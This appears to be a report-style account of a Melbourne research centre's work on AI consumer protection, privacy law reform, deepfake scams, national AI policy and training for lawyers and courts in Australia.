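In 2023, Miller, Paterson and Henrietta Lyons argued that automated financial advice needs clear accountability. A customer may not discover for years that an app gave her bad advice, and by then the app's owner, the software developer and the seller of the investment can each blame the others. The Treasury review does not settle whether current law deals with this, because it excluded the separate statute that sets parallel rules for financial services. CHOICE asked the government to copy any improvements into that statute.

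The Centre also studied the chatbots that telephone companies use for customer service. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet customers, funded the project in 2021. Paterson, Coghlan, Maker and Reeva Lederman set out to examine the chatbots' service, transparency, safety, privacy and security, according to CAIDE. Privacy and transparency matter even when a chatbot's answers are correct, because it can still collect too much data or conceal that it is a machine.

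Other evidence suggests that many customers want to be able to bypass chatbots. In CHOICE's survey of 1,058 households in early 2024, 80% agreed that businesses should let customers speak to a person if they are unhappy with an AI decision. ACCAN and five other groups argued in the joint submission that forcing people to use an AI chatbot to reach customer service could be an unfair trading practice.

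### Deepfake scams and who pays for them

Scammers use AI to fake celebrity endorsements and to clone the voices of people's relatives, and consumer law is of little use against scammers who can't be found. Paterson's current work includes deepfake fraud, according to her Broad Institute speaker biography, *Jeannie Marie Paterson*. The Centre held a policy forum on the subject with Melbourne Business School in November 2024, and CAIDE's *Publications* lists the resulting paper, *Demystifying Generative AI, Synthetic Content and Fraud*.

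If the scammer cannot be made to pay, the loss falls on the victim or on a business that could have stopped the scam, such as the bank that sent the payment or a social media platform that may have earned money from the fake advert. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telecommunications companies and some digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, respond to and report scams. A business that breaches these duties can be liable for the victim's loss.

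The United Kingdom is more generous to victims. Since October 2024, its payments regulator has required banks to reimburse most people who were tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 a claim. Victims do not have to show that the bank did anything wrong. This protects them even when a careful bank could not have prevented the loss, and it gives banks a strong reason to block suspicious payments. However, the platforms that carried the fake adverts do not share the cost. The Australian framework covers platforms too, but victims must show that a particular business failed in its duties, which is difficult when that business holds the evidence.

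### The Treasury review

Treasury took submissions for four weeks in October and November 2024 and reported in October 2025. Its main finding was that the Australian Consumer Law is "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI. It suggested clarifying the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer" for software, and possibly adjusting a defence for manufacturers that keep updating a product after selling it. In Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), the government called these "a handful of minor changes", to make "when appropriate".

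Most respondents broadly supported the existing law. In its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, the finance industry body AFIA opposed any amendments specific to AI. Consumer groups disagreed, and the law professor David Lindsay wanted a new class of digital goods with its own guarantees, as InnovationAus' *Treasury checks in on AI's consumer law impact* reported. Treasury replied to the main criticisms as follows.

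| Gap that critics raised | Treasury's response |
|---|---|
| Chatbots may cause psychological harm, but the statute's definition of personal injury leaves out mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness | A claim may be possible in some cases, though no court has yet applied the rules on defective goods to psychological harm |
| No guarantee specifically promises software updates | New guarantees for all software are outside the review's scope |
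| AI is opaque, so consumers struggle to prove what caused their loss | The burden of proof is appropriate, and there is too little evidence to justify reversing it |
| AI products need new safety rules | There is no evidence for a mandatory standard at present, but ministers could make one later |

Treasury's response on proof is the least convincing. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024) called opacity the largest challenge for consumers trying to use their rights, and Treasury acknowledged this difficulty. But if people cannot see how an algorithm has treated them, few will complain and little evidence will reach a review, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. Treasury also cited a 2023 survey in which 31% of consumers who had acted on a recent problem had not yet resolved it. The survey covered problems with all kinds of products, and AI is likely to make some of them harder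 to resolve.

Treasury concluded that Australians have protections similar to Europeans', and in some cases better ones. That comparison will soon become less favourable to Australia, because a new European Union law on defective products gives injured people better access to information and presumes in some circumstances that a product was defective. The law applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

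Paterson and Maker largely agree with Treasury that flexible, general rules can cope with new technology. They differ on how much to adjust those rules, since "recalibrating" the law suggests more than clarifying two definitions and a defence.

The final report cites neither Paterson nor the Centre. Treasury's discussion paper cited a different chapter, on product liability, from the handbook that contains Paterson and Maker's chapter. Treasury published 53 submissions, and it is unclear whether Paterson or the Centre wrote one. Her work did reach the review indirectly, because CHOICE cited the 2021 draft of her chapter with Maker at least twice. The consumer groups used her work to show the law's strengths as well as its gaps. One citation supported the point that the existing ban on misleading claims may already cover a virtual assistant's bad recommendations.

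### A ban on unfair trading

Treasury was confident in the law partly because of a reform on unfair trading practices that parliament had not yet passed. These practices exploit or manipulate consumers without necessarily misleading them. For example, a website might state its subscription terms accurately but make customers click through ten screens to cancel. That may not be misleading, and a court might not find it bad enough to be unconscionable.

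In December 2018, before the Centre existed, Paterson suggested in *Unwrapping your rights with your Christmas gadgets* that it might be an unfair trading practice for a company to "trick or manipulate consumers into buying products they can't use or afford". In 2020 she and Bant made a fuller case for banning such practices. A ban could apply to a company's whole method of selling, so a regulator would not have to find a false statement or prove the extreme behaviour that unconscionability requires. But "unfair" is vague, so businesses may not know in advance whether ordinary persuasion, such as a countdown to the end of a sale, would break the law.

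In October 2024 the government announced a general ban and bans on specific practices. Its consultation paper the following month proposed that the general ban cover conduct that unreasonably distorts or manipulates a consumer's economic decisions, or is likely to, and that also causes or is likely to cause material detriment. The ban would cover some of the targeted advertising that worried Paterson and her colleagues, but a consumer would still need to find out that an algorithm had singled her out. CHOICE wanted the ban to cover the whole economy, apply to current and future practices, and carry a full range of penalties and remedies.

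The government released an exposure draft, a version of the law for public comment, in February 2026. *Unfair trading practices* (2026), a University of Sydney Law School submission dated 16 March, responded by citing the government's earlier statements that it would stop businesses "ripping off Australians", that existing laws were sufficient for AI, and that it would close any gaps. Treasury had relied on the coming ban when it answered concerns about manipulative online practices, so a narrow ban would also weaken its finding that the law is ready for AI.

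## Submissions, expert advice and training for lawyers

Paterson's research reached the Treasury review through other people's submissions, but the Centre also writes its own. Governments publish most of the submissions they receive, so readers can compare what the Centre asked for with what the government later did. A match rarely proves that the Centre influenced the decision, because many others have usually asked for the same thing.

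### The University's response in 2019

The University sent the government advice on AI before the Centre existed. In June 2019 it responded to the consultation on voluntary principles for ethical AI that Henrietta Lyons later studied. The University of Melbourne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists 15 contributors, including Paterson and Miller.

Their main complaint was that the government had defined the subject too narrowly. They objected to a framework for AI alone because other software can be just as unfair or intrusive, and because a company could escape the rules by calling its product something else. They preferred to speak of automated decision-making, whatever technology it used.

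The draft principles also left out consent. The University wanted to add it, but saw much the same problems with one-off consent that Paterson and Damian Clifford described a year later. It also pointed out that a worker may have no real choice about using an app her job requires, and that data about one person may affect her friends and family. The University therefore proposed that organisations use data only in ways the people affected could reasonably expect and accept.

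The framework also omitted robustness. Changes to a few pixels, too small for a person to notice, can make an AI system misread an image, and such systems are poor at detecting when a problem is unlike anything in their training. The University asked for human oversight to catch these errors. It also wanted penalties for breaking any legal requirements in the framework, a cheap and quick remedy outside the courts, and a Technology Commissioner within the Australian Human Rights Commission.

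The government's final list, published in November 2019, included reliability and safety. This is close to the University's point about robustness, though the University was one of many respondents. Consent did not become a principle, and the list stayed voluntary. According to Digital Rights Watch's *The Fight for Digital Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), Australia still had no AI-specific law in March 2025, only these principles, a voluntary safety standard and a set of proposed duties.

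### Who writes the Centre's submissions

The Centre made three submissions in its first year. Its professional staff led them, with advice from academics and the University's government relations adviser. Among these staff, Adam Lodders had worked on data policy for the Victorian government, and Gabby Bush had run a digital government project for the United Nations in Samoa. Academics wrote more of the later submissions, according to the lists in CAIDE's *End of Year Report* (2021) and CAIDE's *AI, Regulation and Government*.

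| Year | Consultation | Led or written by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | National AI Action Plan | Lodders |
| 2020 | Australia's AI and autonomous systems capabilities | Bush |
| 2020 | Privacy Act Review | Lodders, with six contributors |
| 2021 | ACCC inquiry into digital advertising | Paterson |
| 2021 | Digital identity legislation | Megan Prictor, Mark Taylor and Bush |
| 2021 | United Nations questionnaire on AI and disability | Maker, Paterson, Bush and three others |
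| 2022 | ACCC inquiry into digital platforms | Paterson, Cohney, Bush and two others |
| 2023 | Treasury consultation on digital platforms | Cohney, Liam Harding and Suelette Dreyfus |

Harding also worked on the 2022 submission, having joined the Centre as an undergraduate intern the year before. By the Centre's count, the ACCC quoted that submission twice and cited it six times.

### The Privacy Act Review

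The submission with the best-documented reception went to the Attorney-General's Department for its review of the Privacy Act 1988, the main federal law on how government agencies and many businesses handle personal information. The Department's *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* (2021) attributes the submission jointly to the Centre and Melbourne Law School. The submission's contributors were Paterson, Kobi Leins, Chris Culnane of the computing school, and the law academics Karin Clark, Megan Richardson and Mark Taylor. Four of the six had also worked on the University's 2019 response.

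The Centre's 2020 annual report lists the submission among that year's work, while its 2021 report gives 2021 as the year researchers prepared it. Late 2020 is more likely, because submissions were due on 29 November 2020, according to MinterEllison's *Release of the Privacy Act Review Issues Paper* (2020). The department keeps its online copy in a folder labelled January 2021, which may explain the confusion.

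CAIDE lists the submission's topics as AI and data, automated decision-making, consent, disclosure, enforcement and design. According to the discussion paper, the Centre and the Law School wanted companies to obtain express consent before profiling people or targeting adverts at them. The ACCC had recommended this in 2019 and wanted any setting that relies on consent to be off by default.

The request seems to conflict with Paterson's argument, also from 2020, that consent is a weak safeguard. The default removes part of the conflict because it protects people who never open their settings. It gives much less protection to people who click "accept" on every banner to reach the page.

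The department cited the Centre's request that companies get customers' consent before direct marketing, but did not adopt it. It pointed to Europe, where websites must ask before they use tracking cookies and reviews had found that these consent requests overwhelm people. It instead proposed an unqualified right to object, which would let companies market directly to customers until they objected.

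By the Centre's count, the discussion paper quotes its submission 3 times and cites it 37 times, and the final report quotes it once and cites it 17 times. The department received 200 submissions, so these figures suggest that officials read the Centre's closely. But a citation may refer to an idea that the department later rejected, and some footnotes in the discussion paper list more than 20 submissions for a single point.

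### What became law

In September 2023 the government agreed to 38 of the review's 116 proposals. It agreed "in principle" to another 68, which meant more consultation, according to iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent*. The Centre later signed an open letter with CHOICE and other groups asking the government to implement the reforms in 2024.

Parliament passed a first set of changes in November 2024, which received royal assent on 10 December as Act No. 128 (Federal Register of Legislation 2024). From 10 December 2026, the Act requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies. This applies when a program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must state the kinds of decisions involved and the kinds of personal information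 the program uses.

The applicant in the invented loan case could therefore learn from the bank's policy that a program uses income and repayments to help decide on loans. She would not learn that the threshold is $50,000, or that her repayments caused the refusal. The new duty does little to make decisions contestable, because it does not give her a contrastive explanation or a right to have a person review the decision. European law goes further by giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

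The Act introduced new penalties and a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, which took effect in June 2025. Culnane and Rubinstein, one of whom is a contributor to the Centre, had asked for something similar in a personal submission, *Submission to the Review of the Privacy Act 1988*. They argued that Australia lacked effective enforcement backed by both legal and technical expertise, and that individuals needed stronger rights to take action themselves. The new right covers only intentional or reckless invasions, so it does not help someone whose data a company loses through carelessness.

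The 2024 Act left the rules on consent largely unchanged. A draft bill, explained in the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform*, would require consent to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous, so a pre-ticked box would probably not count. A company would need consent to trade personal information, which includes passing it to others for direct marketing. A company that targeted adverts using only its own customers' data would not need express consent under that rule, although customers could opt out. The Centre would therefore get part of what it asked for.

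The bill would also allow organisations to handle personal information only when this is "fair and reasonable". One test would be what a reasonable person in the individual's position would expect, and a statement in a privacy policy would not be enough to make a practice expected. This closely resembles the University's 2019 proposal. But many other submissions to the review also favoured a test of fairness or reasonable expectations, so neither the University nor the Centre can claim sole credit.

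### National AI policy

The Centre has contributed less visibly to policy on AI itself. In 2020 it responded to the Australian Government's proposed AI Action Plan. The government's *AI Discussion Paper* emphasised AI's economic potential and cited a prediction that digital innovation would be worth $315 billion to Australia by 2028.

The industry department held a broader consultation, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", in 2023. The Centre's list of submissions does not include one to this consultation. ADM+S, a separate research centre in which Melbourne and eight other universities collaborate, did respond.

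Paterson was able to advise the government more directly the following year, when she joined its AI expert group, according to CAIDE. The group advised the industry department while the department was working on mandatory guardrails, ten proposed legal duties for high-risk AI that the government released for consultation in September 2024. One would have required organisations to let people challenge the use or results of an AI system, which is in line with Lyons and Miller's research on contestability. The Centre has not published Paterson's advice, so it is hard to tell whether she influenced that proposal. Its 2024 annual report mentions no submission on the guardrails.

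In July 2024 Cheong gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on the digital transformation of workplaces, representing the University's Future of Work research initiative rather than the Centre. Michael Wildenauer, who teaches for the Centre, joined an Australian Human Rights Commission expert group on neurotechnology (devices that record or influence brain activity).

Paterson trained Treasury staff on current issues in consumer protection in 2024. Treasury began its review of AI and consumer law that year, so its officials may have learned from her without citing her.

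The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025. It relied mainly on existing laws and did not adopt the ten guardrails. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) describes the plan's aim as ensuring that everyone benefits from AI "across all regions, industries and communities". Two doctoral students at the Centre, Susie Sheldrick and Joshua Rose, had already found that state and federal schemes to help small businesses use AI were not enough for rural firms. They recommended training tailored to those firms' needs and more attention to their dependence on foreign-owned platforms.

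An Office of AI and a joint parliamentary committee followed in 2026, and a proposal for an AI safety regulator came in November. The Centre's selected list of policy papers includes no submission on the national plan or these later steps.

### Present harms and severe risks

Very little of this policy work concerns severe risks from the most capable models, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. The Centre mostly deals with harms that technology can cause now, such as hidden profiling of consumers, surveillance of workers and harm to litigants whose lawyers rely on invented cases. None of its five research themes is about severe risks. The University's 2019 request for robust systems is relevant to those risks, but the example it gave was a misread image.

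Mariam Nadeem, a research assistant, represented the Centre at the Australian AI Safety Forum in November 2024. Paterson spoke about regulating AI risk, deepfakes and online safety at a Pacific security conference in Fiji the same year.

This focus suits the staff's expertise, and present harms are serious enough to justify it. Some of the same tools, such as human oversight and clear liability, may also help with more dangerous systems. But a safety regulator might have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and research on refunds and privacy policies offers little help with that decision.

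### Why lawyers struggle with new technology

Much of the Centre's recent advice is for lawyers. Its main study of the profession, *New Legal Thinking for Emerging Technologies*, came out in March 2024 after three years of research funded by the Menzies grant. Fahimeh Abedi, a research fellow who specialises in resolving disputes online, wrote it with Miller and Atif Ahmad. The research program used "systems thinking", an approach common in engineering for examining how people and the things they build affect one another. With this approach, researchers look at how law firms and their clients work, as well as what individual lawyers know.

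According to CAIDE, the authors found lawyers ill-equipped for emerging technologies just as clients were asking for more advice on them. Lawyers lacked skills and experience, and worked too little with technology professionals. Many also struggled to see what they could contribute when an organisation adopts a new system, and outdated ideas about a lawyer's job made this worse. For example, a company might consult its lawyers only after it has bought a hiring program, when it is too late to choose one whose decisions can be explained.

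The authors recommended continual training, more attention to ethics, closer work with technologists and changes to lawyers' roles. The findings are plausible, but the Centre's summary gives no figures on how common each problem is. The Centre also runs the kind of courses the authors recommended, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

### Five closed forums

The Centre held five policy forums in response to the study between August and November 2024. Each began with a discussion paper and brought together experts from fields such as law, economics and technology. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Centre produced a paper after each forum.

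| Forum | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property and creative industries | May developers train models on copyrighted work, who owns the output, and how should the law protect Indigenous culture? |
| Legal education | How will junior lawyers learn their trade if AI does more of the routine work? |
| Competition and markets | Do a few companies gain too much power by controlling cloud computing and several stages of AI production? |
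| Synthetic content and truth | How should election law and social policy respond to deepfakes? |
| Synthetic content and fraud | How should the law deal with deepfake scams? |

The rule makes it easier for a company lawyer to admit that existing practice is poor. But readers of the papers cannot tell which participants had a commercial interest in a given argument. This matters most for copyright and competition.

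In July 2025 the Centre published *AI in the Law Snapshot*, a survey of the rules on AI in the legal sector. The Centre lists it with the forum papers.

### Judges and visiting officials

The Centre also works with courts. In September 2024 Paterson, the computer scientist Ed Hovy and doctoral student Damian Curran showed judges of Victoria's County Court what AI could do for the justice system and where it could go wrong. They gave practical demonstrations and took questions. Curran was studying how language models invent legal information, which can mislead a court if a lawyer fails to check it. Paterson and Hovy also spoke at a Coroners Court conference. Paterson and three other legal academics won funding for a project on judicial reasoning in the age of AI.

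The training for Vietnamese lawyers grew out of the Menzies program, with money from Australia's foreign affairs department. It is meant to help them give sound legal and ethical advice on new technology. In June 2024, officials from Viet Nam's Ministry of Justice came to Melbourne for a three-day workshop. They studied generative AI and data protection on the first day, Singapore's methods for checking AI systems and the European Union's AI law on the second, and deepfakes and online harm on the third.

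The visitors were most interested in the "AI value chain", which sets out the stages from developing a model to using it. It helps a government see where it can regulate. A country that imports most of its AI may have little control over how a foreign company trains a model, but it can set rules for the local bank or hospital that uses it. At the ministry's request, the officials also met lawyers from two Australian firms to hear how they used AI at work.

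The Centre's work with India began in 2020, when it worked with Jindal Global University to compare the roles of consent and fairness in Australian and Indian data protection law. Paterson and Taylor published an article on the subject in 2021. Both also contributed to the Privacy Act submission, so they brought the same research interests to the Centre's advice in Australia.

A later project, BUILD, concerns AI in digital healthcare. The Centre runs it with NALSAR University of Law and the firm Ikigai Law, and the foreign affairs department funded it in 2023. The partners want to find out what stops developers from designing health tools that work for everyone, and to write ethical policies for those tools. Ten delegates from India met experts in Melbourne, Sydney and Canberra in October 2024, and the project team then used those discussions to develop policy recommendations.
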